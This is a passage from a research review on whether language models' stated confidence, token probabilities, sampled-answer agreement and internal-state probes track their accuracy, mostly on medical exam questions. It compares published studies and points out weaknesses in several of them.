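|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 0.90 |
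| 80 | 5 | 85 | 0.97 |

Self-knowledge is perfect in all three rows, but AUROC rises with accuracy. The weaker model makes more lucky guesses, and it rightly gives them the same low confidence as its wrong answers. This probably explains some of the difference between gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-5.5. It can't explain all of it, since an AUROC of 0.58 is well below that of even the weakest model in the table. But this comparison doesn't show how much self-knowledge the two models have, because real models are often partly right or confidently mistaken, and the table leaves out both cases.

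Other factors can lower a strong model's AUROC. Its few errors may be near misses that are hard to detect, and a larger share of them may be mistakes in the answer key. Differences in AUROC between models therefore reflect both self-knowledge and other effects, some of which raise AUROC and some of which lower it.

A model may also have information about its uncertainty that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, as Bentegeac and colleagues' results for token probabilities suggest. A weak model with a low AUROC may therefore be able to detect its uncertainty but report it badly.

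Cacioli's results for token probabilities show no advantage for stronger models. Of four small open models that answered trivia questions, Gemma-2-9B was the most accurate, with 63% right, but had the lowest AUROC, at 0.76. The base version of Llama-3-8B was the least accurate, with 48% right, but had the highest AUROC, at 0.85. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised the base model's accuracy by 26 points and Gemma's by 17. Four models of similar size are too few to establish a general rule, and the pattern was absent on a second set of questions, but the results show that a less accurate model can have more informative confidence.

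The M-ratio is meant to remove the effect of skill, but Servajean and Servajean measured it for only three models, too few to tell whether it rises with accuracy. A study of models answering medical questions could follow the design that McIntosh and colleagues used with people. It would need thousands of two-option questions, models of widely different accuracy, and separate questions for measuring skill and confidence. Finding lower M-ratios in weaker models would be much stronger evidence for Kruger and Dunning's explanation than any overconfidence gap.

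## Does asking for confidence differently make it more accurate?

Rewording the prompt often changes the confidence a model states, but it rarely brings that confidence much closer to accuracy. The best-supported change is to have the model consider other answers before it rates its own. Most of the evidence for this comes from general knowledge and mathematics questions, and the results on medical questions are weaker.

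### Expert personas and worked examples

Giving a model a persona made little difference to its confidence in one test. Dai and Wang told GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster, which might have led it to express doubt as such people do, but its M-ratio (the share of the available information that its confidence uses) hardly changed on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Personas may not improve accuracy either. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, lists a test on 2,410 MMLU questions in which an expert persona made no significant difference.

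A persona can still change a model's tone. *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (2025) had models check reports of clinical trials against CONSORT, a standard list of what such reports should contain. Role-play prompts made the models express more doubt and worked examples made them more assertive, but neither clearly improved their answers. In the 47-language fact-checking study, prompting models to act as professional fact-checkers raised selective accuracy, but some models gave more verdicts and others gave fewer.

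Worked examples that are simply solved cases may only make a model more confident, though examples could also show it that low confidence is acceptable when a case is unclear. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* tested models on identifying where in the brain patients' epileptic seizures began. Solved examples raised average confidence by about 14%, and examples with reasoning written by an epilepsy specialist raised it by 21%. The study calculated confidence from the likelihoods the models assigned to the possible regions, so stated confidence might respond differently.

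Higher confidence is an improvement only if accuracy rises with it. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) found that worked examples lowered the accuracy of MedGemma, Google's medical model, by 11.9%. A model that became both more confident and less accurate would be more overconfident, though these two studies tested different models and tasks.

### A different scale

Models mostly give round numbers on a scale from 0 to 100, so a scale with fewer steps might suit them better. Dai and Wang tried five scales on seven models, using MMLU, school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions. The scale from 0 to 20 gave every model an M-ratio 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the usual scale from 0 to 100 did. The scale from 0 to 5 was the worst for all of them. The scale from 0 to 20 has one step for each multiple of five from 0 to 100, so it loses little detail that the models would have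 used.

Unusual rating scales made the models' confidence less accurate. When the lowest permitted rating was 60, GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. The models kept giving ratings near 100 instead of spreading them over the allowed range. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell well outside the limits.

The gain from the 0–20 scale is small, and Cacioli's objection to M-ratios calculated from confidence ratings applies here. M-ratios also measure discrimination rather than calibration, so a higher M-ratio doesn't show that the models' stated confidence was closer to their accuracy.

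### Rating the alternatives

A model that rates only its own answer doesn't have to compare it with anything. If it also rates competing answers, the ratings may be inconsistent with each other. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) had Qwen3-8B rate its own answer and alternatives it had generated. Only one answer could be right, but the ratings often added up to more than 100%, especially when the model's first answer was wrong.

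Moore divided each rating by the total, which makes use of this difference. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to its answer on each of two questions, but its ratings add up to 120% on the first and 200% on the second. Dividing by the total lowers its confidence to 75% on the first question and 45% on the second. The adjustment lowers confidence most when the model gives high ratings to several answers, so it could improve discrimination as well as calibration.

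Changing the prompt improved calibration only modestly on questions about medical images. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including prompts that asked for reasoning, mentioned a penalty or split the task into stages. Asking for several candidate answers was the only change that consistently improved the calibration of stated confidence. On open-ended questions, it lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.419 to 0.356, which is still very poor.

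### Reasons against the answer

Asking a model for counterarguments to its answer adds reasons for doubt to text that otherwise favours that answer. Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on photographs and short histories of patients with mouth lesions. One prompt asked for three diagnoses with probabilities, a second asked the model to reason silently first, and a third asked it to give a provisional diagnosis and critique it, after which it could revise its answer.

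The critique prompt had an ECE of 0.258 and a Brier score of 0.258, slightly better than the direct prompt's 0.279 and 0.291. The reason-first prompt did best, at 0.247 and 0.238. Hassanein and colleagues didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance.

These differences in ECE may also rest on far fewer cases than the 300 the paper describes. The paper reports 165 correct diagnoses with the reason-first prompt and 144 with the direct prompt, so one prompt must have been right and the other wrong on at least 21 cases. But it counts only six such cases. All of its overall accuracy figures would fit a sample of 33 cases, and in a sample that small, differences in ECE of this size would mean very little.

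Unusual symptoms are another possible reason for doubt. *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration* (2024) adjusted models' confidence according to how atypical each case was, which improved ECE and Brier scores on three sets of medical questions.

### Presenting the answer as someone else's

Models state more confidence in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias" and found it while investigating why post-trained models are worse calibrated than base models. Post-training changes a model's parameters and usually adds a chat format, in which markers separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Earlier studies had tested post-trained models only in that format, so either change could have caused the worse calibration.

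To separate the effect of post-training (which the paper calls instruction tuning) from that of the chat format, the researchers tested a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They ran MMLU on the base version of each model with plain text, the post-trained version with the same plain text, and the post-trained version in the chat format. The difference between the first two results is the effect of post-training, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the format.

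Average expected calibration error (ECE), measured from token probabilities, was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 after post-training and 0.22 with the chat format added. Post-training caused most of the increase in calibration error, but it also raised accuracy from 68% to 72%. The chat format added another percentage point of accuracy.

The researchers then asked about confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". In the chat format, they put the answer either in the assistant's message or in the user's. The table shows the average ECE for the six models.

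| Set-up | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Post-trained, plain text | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Post-trained, chat, answer from the assistant | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Post-trained, chat, answer from the user | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

Average confidence was higher when the answer came from the assistant, by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. The abstract's "up to 26%" appears to be the 27-point figure for phrases, rounded down instead of up. For Qwen3-30B, the difference with phrases was 46 points.

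A tendency to agree with the user would have had the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, since it would otherwise have given a different one.

The same pattern appeared on school mathematics problems, on MMLU questions without answer options, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The average difference was 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA, which is the closest of these to fact-checking. For GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested only on MMLU, the average difference was 8 to 22 points. They didn't test medical questions separately.

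A user can apply this remedy by putting the question and the model's answer into a new message and asking how likely the answer is to be correct, without saying that the model wrote it. This requires no training and no access to the model's internals.

The experiment doesn't show how well this would work on answers a model chose itself. The researchers presented all four options of each question in turn, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong and a calibrated model would have averaged 25% confidence. The models averaged between about 50% and 79%, depending on the method, when the answer came from the assistant, and between 34% and 61% when it came from the user. Any change that lowered confidence across the board would therefore have improved ECE. In normal use, a model rates only the option it picked. Those picks were right 73% of the time in the chat format, so the same drop in confidence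 could make the model underconfident.

Some of the difference may come from the wording, which also changed with the speaker. For percentages and phrases, the prompt asked about "your answer" when the assistant had given the answer and "the answer" when the user had.

The remedy also shows little sign of improving discrimination. The paper doesn't report AUROC, and its plots show no clear separation between the confidence given to right and wrong answers. Even with the answer presented as the user's, percentages had an average Brier score of 0.35, which is worse than the 0.19 from giving every option 25%.

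### Reasoning before rating

Reasoning step by step could reveal problems with an answer or produce a long argument in favour of it. It has helped little on medical questions. *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Techniques for Accuracy and Confidence Elicitation in Medical LLMs* (Naderi, Atf and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on Persian medical board questions. Step-by-step prompts improved accuracy but also led to overconfidence, and prompts with an emotional appeal inflated confidence further. Byun and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning improved calibration little or not at all on medical images. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, step-by-step reasoning lowered MedGemma's accuracy by 5.7%.

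Reasoning models have done better on general questions. In Moore's life-expectancy test, they adjusted their confidence to difficulty much more than chat models did. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base models. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets and placed its confidence in one of ten ranges. The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier scores and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

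Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was 7 points less accurate than the ordinary version, but its ECE was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC was higher (0.721 against 0.643).

The paper gives identical figures for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, in every column of its main results. One set is probably a copying error. Leaving out one of the two models changes the count to 27 of 30, so the overall result still holds. But Qwen3 was the only model the researchers could test with reasoning switched on and off, so the error may affect some of their most direct evidence that the reasoning itself makes the difference.

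To find out which part of the reasoning matters, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit the reasoning one model had written before answering trivia questions. The model then read the edited text and rated its confidence again. To test the part about confidence, the researchers simply cut it off.

| Reasoning text before the rating | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
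| Without alternatives and changes of direction | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Models' calibration improved far more when they reasoned about the question than when they reasoned about their confidence. With the alternatives removed, the reasoning gave no better expected calibration error (ECE) than no reasoning. This may explain the disappointing medical results, since an ordinary model told to reason step by step often only argues for one answer.

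The researchers also gave three ordinary models three worked examples of reasoning that weighs alternatives. On trivia questions, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose by less than 2 points. The other two models improved less on ECE, but their AUROC rose by 0.07 and 0.09. Of the prompt changes tested here, adding these examples has the best evidence of improving both calibration and discrimination.

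Reasoning helped less on hard questions. On graduate-level questions outside mathematics, the reasoning models had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.59, not much better than guessing. The same may be true in medicine, as Kim and colleagues found that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were still overconfident on clinical problems designed to defeat familiar patterns of reasoning. However, they measured confidence by how consistent a model's answers were across repeated samples, not by asking the model for it.

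### Self-knowledge or a second attempt?

A better rating after reasoning doesn't necessarily show better self-knowledge, because the model has more to go on. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes two quantities:

confidence before reasoning = P(right | question)

confidence after answering = P(right | question, reasoning, answer)

The first is an estimate of whether the model will solve the problem, while the second is closer to checking finished work. Such checking probably explains why the confidence of Moran and Whiting's models seemed to match their accuracy on one set of mathematics problems.

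In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied how much reasoning a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 could write before answering 270 general questions. With no reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

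On mathematics questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy from 27% to 56%, so the model was clearly working on the problem as well as judging its answer. On factual questions, accuracy hardly changed (51% to 53%), but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Reasoning can therefore make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones without making the answers much more accurate.

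Podolak and Verma argue that the model has no direct access to its own uncertainty. They suggest that it writes down possible answers, and that its confidence reflects how much those answers conflict. To test this, they had GPT-4o-mini read only the reasoning and predict the answer. With the longest reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's certainty separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the model's own confidence did (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851).

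This shows that most of the useful information was in the text, but not how it got there. The model could have had an internal sign of doubt and written "I'm not sure", which the reader would also pick up. GPT-4o-mini may also have been able to answer some of the questions itself. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful. The token-probability results of Bentegeac and colleagues also suggest that models can have signs of uncertainty before they write them down. The safer conclusion is that this model needed to write out its reasoning before its stated confidence became informative.

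### Do models that evaluate reasoning well also revise it well?

Noticing a weak argument is useful only if the model then changes its conclusion or its confidence. Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues (2026), in *MEDLEY-BENCH*, tested whether 35 models do this on 130 cases. Of these, 27 were medical diagnoses and the rest concerned software, system faults and statistics. They designed 100 of the cases to have no single right answer, so the benchmark mostly can't test whether confidence matches accuracy.

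Each model first analysed a case alone and gave its confidence in five claims. It then reviewed its analysis, using a checklist to identify the claim it was least sure of, the strongest argument against the claim it was most sure of, and any contradictions. Finally, it saw its original analysis alongside the responses of eight other AI models and a summary of the majority view, and could revise again.

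The published scores don't fit well with the main conclusion that larger models are better at evaluating reasoning but not at control (adjusting their approach and resisting unjustified pressure). From the smallest to the largest of four GPT models, the evaluation score rose from 46 to 68, but the control score also rose at every step, from 62 to 82. In the Gemma family, both scores rose with size and then fell for the newest model.

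Across all 35 models, the raw scores for the four abilities measured, including evaluation and control, were closely correlated (0.79 to 0.94). Models that scored well on evaluation also tended to score well on revision. But other AI models assigned the scores by judging the written responses, so fluent, well-organised replies may have scored well on all four.

A separate score measures, without using AI judges, how the models actually changed their confidence. It correlates with the evaluation score at only about 0.4 across the 35 models, and about 0.3 without the smallest model, which did far worse than the others. GPT-5.4 had the highest control score but was below average on this measure, while Llama 4 Scout was above average despite having the second-lowest evaluation score. A model's skill at discussing reasoning therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well it adjusts its confidence.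 One weakness of this measure is that, for the ambiguous cases, it partly rewards moving towards the majority view of 28 other AI models.

Five models revised an average of 37% of their claims when simply asked to review their analysis and 96% when given the checklist. The higher rate may only mean that the models were following the instruction, and it doesn't show that they could tell which claims needed revising.

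## Do token probabilities and repeated sampling track accuracy better?

On multiple-choice medical questions, the probability a model assigns to its answer letter separates right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence does. Token probability seems to lose much of this advantage when the model answers in free text or reasons before it answers. Repeated sampling is more reliable in both situations, but it takes more computation and fails when the model repeats the same mistake across samples.

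### Nine models on licensing questions

Bentegeac and colleagues asked each model 2,522 questions from the American medical licensing exam. The models replied in a fixed sentence pattern, giving an answer letter and then a confidence from 0 to 100, so each reply provided both the letter's token probability and a stated confidence. The researchers chose the models in May 2024 and had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their token probabilities weren't available to outsiders.

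| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Right above token cut-off (%) | Right below it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96 | 59 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94 | 57 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 84 | 48 |
| Gemma 2-27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 85 | 47 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 78 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 78 | 45 |
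| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82 | 45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73 | 45 |

Token probability had a higher AUROC than stated confidence for every model, by 0.14 to 0.26. Two ranges in the paper are slightly off, but this doesn't affect the comparison. The text gives 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability, which leaves out GPT-3.5, and the abstract gives 0.52 to 0.68 for stated confidence, but the table shows 0.51 to 0.70.

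Token probability also did better on exam questions from India, France, Taiwan and mainland China. But on the 3,413 mainland Chinese questions, its AUROC was only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8B. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that the smallest models were trained on little Chinese text, which would explain why they also got fewer of these questions right. Small models' token probabilities may therefore be least useful in languages that were rare in their training data.

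Changing the prompt made little difference. Three worked examples raised the AUROC of token probability by 0.04 for GPT-3.5 and 0.03 for Llama 3.1-8B, and telling the models that they were medical experts had no measurable effect. Using the probability of the whole reply instead of the answer letter lowered the AUROC, from 0.84 to 0.77 for Llama 3.1-70B. This is probably because most of the reply was the prescribed sentence, which a model can write fluently whether or not its answer is correct.

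Token probabilities were still too high, especially in the small models. Those from Gemma 2-9B had a Brier score of 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 from assigning every answer a 50% probability. For GPT-4o, token probability scored 0.09 and stated confidence scored 0.10. GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, so assigning every answer an 89% probability would also have scored about 0.10. Token probability is better for ranking answers than for estimating how likely a particular answer is to be right.

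### Deciding which answers a person should check

A hospital that wants to accept some answers and send the rest to a doctor needs only a ranking and a cut-off. The table below applies the published rates for three cases to 1,000 answers.

| Signal | Sent for review | Errors caught | Right answers sent for review | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, token probability | 283 | 96 | 187 | 14 |
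| GPT-4o, stated confidence | 384 | 81 | 303 | 29 |
| Phi-3-Mini, token probability | 699 | 383 | 316 | 52 |

If doctors used GPT-4o's token probabilities to decide which answers to check, they would check 28% of the answers and catch 87% of the errors. Two-thirds of the answers they checked would be right, but the answers they accepted without checking would be 98% accurate. If they used stated confidence instead, they would check more answers and miss twice as many errors. A good signal can't make up for a weak model, though. With Phi-3-Mini, doctors would check 70% of the answers, and about one in six of those they accepted would still be wrong.

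Bentegeac and colleagues chose each cut-off to maximise the share of right answers above it minus the share of wrong answers above it. This rule contains a hidden judgement about costs. GPT-4o gave about eight right answers for every wrong one, so the rule will send up to eight right answers for review to catch one more error. For Phi-3-Mini, the exchange rate is only about 1.3 to one. A hospital would do better to start from the harm itself. If missing an error is 20 times as costly as a review, then it should review every answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong:

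review if chance of error > cost of a review ÷ cost of a missed error

That calculation needs calibrated probabilities, and these aren't calibrated. GPT-4o's cut-off rounds to 100%, so an answer with a token probability of 99% would go to a doctor. Llama 3.1-8B's cut-off was 91%. A hospital would have to find its own cut-off for each model, using questions it had already marked.

### When the answer is more than a letter

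Savage and colleagues (2025) found that sample consistency tracked accuracy better than token probability or stated confidence on questions about diagnosis and treatment. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on open-ended cases rather than multiple-choice questions, which doctors rarely ask chatbots. Each model answered each question 15 times, and physicians marked the answers. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) builds on this comparison.

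Two methods measured agreement among the answers. In one, GPT-4 counted how many answers matched the most common one. In the other, a program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were. The better of the two methods had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79 for diagnosis and 0.56 to 0.75 for treatment, depending on the model. The similarity scores ranked answers well but nearly all fell between 0.8 and 1, so they were badly calibrated. GPT-4's counts were closer to the true accuracy.

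The exceptions were Llama 3 on diagnosis, where stated confidence worked best, and Llama 2 on treatment, where token probability did. Treatment may be harder because the answer key allows only one treatment when several can be acceptable. A model that alternates between two reasonable drugs will get a low confidence score, while one that always names the second-best drug will get a high score even though its answer is marked wrong.

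Token probability tracked accuracy much less closely here than on multiple-choice licensing questions. One reason is that a model can spread its probability over several wordings of the same diagnosis. Another may be that most of the prompts required the models to write out a rationale before answering.

Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. The models were given four options but wrote longer answers, from which a program extracted the choice. The best signal of accuracy was semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings. They sampled ten answers per question, shuffling the options each time, and grouped the answers by the option chosen. Shuffling probably helps because a model that picks the first option when guessing will then give different answers, which raises its entropy.

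In one run, semantic entropy's AUROC for detecting wrong answers ranged from 0.67 for Mistral-7B to 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1-70B. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, got only 42% of answers right but had an AUROC of 0.87, the same as Llama-3.1-70B, which got 78% right. The spread of a weak model's answers can therefore be a very good indicator of its errors. Llama-3.2-3B was less well calibrated than Llama-3.1-70B, though, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 compared with 0.04.

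Results also varied by subject. On questions about procedures and operations, the models made more errors, and the signal was worse at separating wrong answers from right ones. In speech-language pathology, all ten models got between 27% and 35% right, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although the two reasoning models got more than 80% right in every other specialty. Such a large drop could mean that the answer key has errors, which no confidence signal can predict.

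### Reasoning settles the answer early

Most current models reason at length before they answer, so the probability of the answer letter mainly reflects whether it agrees with the reasoning.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) examined how reasoning affects token probabilities in models that answer questions about images. In one example, the right answer was 2 inches, but the model answered 3 inches both with and without reasoning. When it reasoned, the probability of "3" rose as the text converged on that answer, and ended higher than it was without reasoning.

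Across four sets of questions, reasoning usually raised accuracy but made token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The decline was larger in a model trained to reason than in one prompted to reason. The length of the reasoning doesn't explain this decline, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained a reliable sign of accuracy and often became a better one, probably because the model reasons afresh for each sample and can reach different conclusions on a doubtful question, even if each conclusion looks certain.

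*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar effect in text. Models were more confident when they reasoned before answering, and the increase was larger when their answers were wrong. Stated confidence, by contrast, was better calibrated in the reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested.

The strong results for token probability therefore come from a way of using models that is becoming less common. The models Bentegeac and colleagues tested answered immediately, with a single letter. The AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-4o does not show how well token probabilities would track accuracy in a model that had just written two pages about the case, even if its developer made them available.

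### Twenty answers to each ultrasound case

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated sampling on three reasoning models and GPT-4o. Each model answered each of 94 five-option quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine 20 times. The table gives the AUROC for three measures: the confidence stated with the first answer, the share of answers that agreed with the majority, and a score combining the two kinds of signal.

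| Model | Majority answer right (%) | First stated confidence | Agreement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 55 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Only Gemini clearly benefited from repetition. Its stated confidence was nearly useless, as it was on the Turkish dental exam, but agreement among its repeated answers was informative. For Claude, asking for its confidence once did slightly better than sampling 20 times. With 94 cases, each AUROC is uncertain by about ±0.1, so the differences for the other three models could easily be due to chance.

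The combined score multiplies how often the model chose each option by its average stated confidence in that option, and takes the highest result. If a model picks A in 12 of 20 answers with 80% average confidence and B in the other eight with 90%, A scores 60% × 80% = 48% and B scores 40% × 90% = 36%, so the combined score is 48%. Han and colleagues recommend this score because it was the only one with a statistically significant result for all four models, but they devised it after seeing the data, which they acknowledge could make it look better than it is. It had the lowest ECE for GPT-5 and Claude, but multiplying two numbers below 100% always lowers confidence, which by itself tends to reduce an overconfident model's ECE.

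Agreement among GPT-4o's repeated answers did not separate right answers from wrong ones clearly better than chance, as measured by AUROC. GPT-4o repeated its answers about as consistently as Gemini did (kappa of 0.77 to 0.79, against 0.79 to 0.80), but its majority answer was right far less often. A model that has learned something false, or that misreads an image the same way every time, will give the same wrong answer 20 times. Repeated sampling can therefore show that a model is guessing, but it can't detect an error the model makes consistently.

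Sampling is also slow and expensive. One GPT-5 answer took 71 seconds on average, while 20 answers took 29 minutes and used about 128,000 tokens. Running the requests in parallel would reduce the wait but not the cost. Han and colleagues found that about ten answers were enough for stable results, which would halve the cost.

### Length, questions and "Wait"

Testoni and Calixto looked for a signal that takes less computation, using the text that reasoning models already generate. They counted the tokens in the reasoning, the self-directed questions, and the number of times "Wait" appeared. They used 40% of the answers, marked right or wrong, to fit a formula that turned these counts into a confidence score, and tested it on the remaining 60%. The table gives results for the common specialties, such as cardiology and paediatrics.

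| Signal | Answers needed | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-70B | AUROC, s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Probability of the whole reply | 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Counts from the reasoning | 1 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Three simple counts tracked accuracy almost as well as sampling ten answers for DeepSeek, but no better than the probability of the whole reply for s1.1. The counts had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for both models, but this comparison favored them because the researchers fitted the counts' formula to marked answers and did not fit the other signals this way.

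Longer reasoning predicted a wrong answer in both models. The word "Wait" was a less dependable predictor, since each additional use lowered confidence in the fitted formula for DeepSeek but raised it for s1.1. The word may reflect doubt in DeepSeek and a useful habit of checking in s1.1, so a model that sounds hesitant isn't necessarily likely to be wrong. The method also helped s1.1 little in less common specialties.

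### Reading internal states

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, it holds a list of thousands of numbers for every token, which the next layer takes as its input. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from one of these lists whether an answer is right:

probability of being right = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

The h values are the model's internal numbers. Training on labeled examples sets the weights w and the constant b without changing the model itself. The function σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1.

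Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested probes on four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They paired each of 500 American medical licensing questions with one right and one wrong answer, and asked each model whether the answer was medically correct. The probe used the model's internal state from before the model replied. On questions the probe hadn't been trained on, its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.80. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test questions to pick the best layer.

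Mishra and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. Moving to specialties missing from the training questions lowered the AUROC by 0.03. Rewriting the questions as a patient might ask them, as clinical notes or in slang lowered it by about 0.10 on average. Moving to a different set of exam questions lowered it by 0.12 in one case and 0.21 in the other, the Indian entrance exams, where it fell to between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting some of the Indian questions in the American style didn't help. By elimination, they suspect the drop comes from the way the examiners wrote the wrong options. A probe that works well on one exam may be nearly useless on another.

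The probes did clearly better than sampling, by 0.06 to 0.11, but the sampling method used only three samples per question. For the two larger models, the probes did no better than P(True), which needs no training. Their raw scores were badly calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34.

This test doesn't directly show whether models can detect their own errors, because they judged answers that someone else had supplied. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) used the models' own answers to questions on facts, logic and mathematics. In five open models, probes read after the answer had a higher AUROC than stated confidence, by 0.07 on mathematics, 0.10 on facts and 0.15 on logic. The probes were generally best calibrated in the middle layers and often got worse in later layers, possibly because some of the information was lost before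 the model wrote anything.

Outsiders can't read the internal states of commercial models, so Kale could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only by prompting them for a numerical confidence rating. On mathematics, the confidence they stated after answering had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.62 for the open models. The strongest models' stated confidence may capture more of the information their internal states hold about whether an answer is correct, but this comparison can't show how much it misses.

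### Do models hold information that they don't report?

They do to some extent, and the simplest evidence is still the nine-model comparison. Llama 3.1-70B wrote an answer letter and, a few words later, its confidence in that answer. The letter's probability separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.58 for the stated confidence. Nobody trained a classifier or gave the model an answer key, so the useful information must have been in the model when it chose the letter, but little of it reached the stated confidence. When the model stated its confidence, the preceding text contained the letter but not its probability, although the network could in principle have recomputed how close the choice had been.

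*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes could predict both a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy from its internal states, but that the two depended on unrelated combinations of the internal numbers. Stated confidence may not match accuracy because the model works out how sure to sound separately from how likely it is to be right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model that forecasts events and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts that the model gave with 93% confidence came true 70% of the time.

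However, probes are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they look, because researchers train them on answers already marked right or wrong. A probe may learn that questions about rare drug interactions tend to go wrong, which is knowledge about the questions rather than the model. Moran and Whiting found that models' own judgements largely reflect how difficult questions are for models in general. Researchers could test a probe by training it on one model's internal states to predict another model's errors. If it did equally well, it wouldn't be measuring self-knowledge.

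In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using its internal state after it had read a question but before it wrote anything. Probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did better than the confidence the models stated in advance. The probe's score also tended to be low when a model replied "I don't know", so the signal is related to what the model does. But a model could decline a question because it looks hard for anyone, so the results don't show whether the probes detect what the model itself knows or how hard the question is in general.

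*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found almost no hidden knowledge of accuracy in a model's internal state. The internal state contained more information about the model's confidence than its stated confidence or a calibrated measure of its output did. But it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, against 0.62 for the calibrated measure. It also gave no sign that the model was declining questions because it could tell, beyond its ordinary confidence, that it would be wrong. A model's internal confidence can be detailed but mistaken, in which case no method of reading it will reveal the errors.

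## Can recalibration or training close the gap?

Recalibration can bring a model's average confidence close to its accuracy on questions similar to those used to fit the correction, but it barely improves how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Training can improve both, though its benefits shrink on subjects and in languages outside the training data, and trained models still tend to assign high confidence to mistakes they make consistently.

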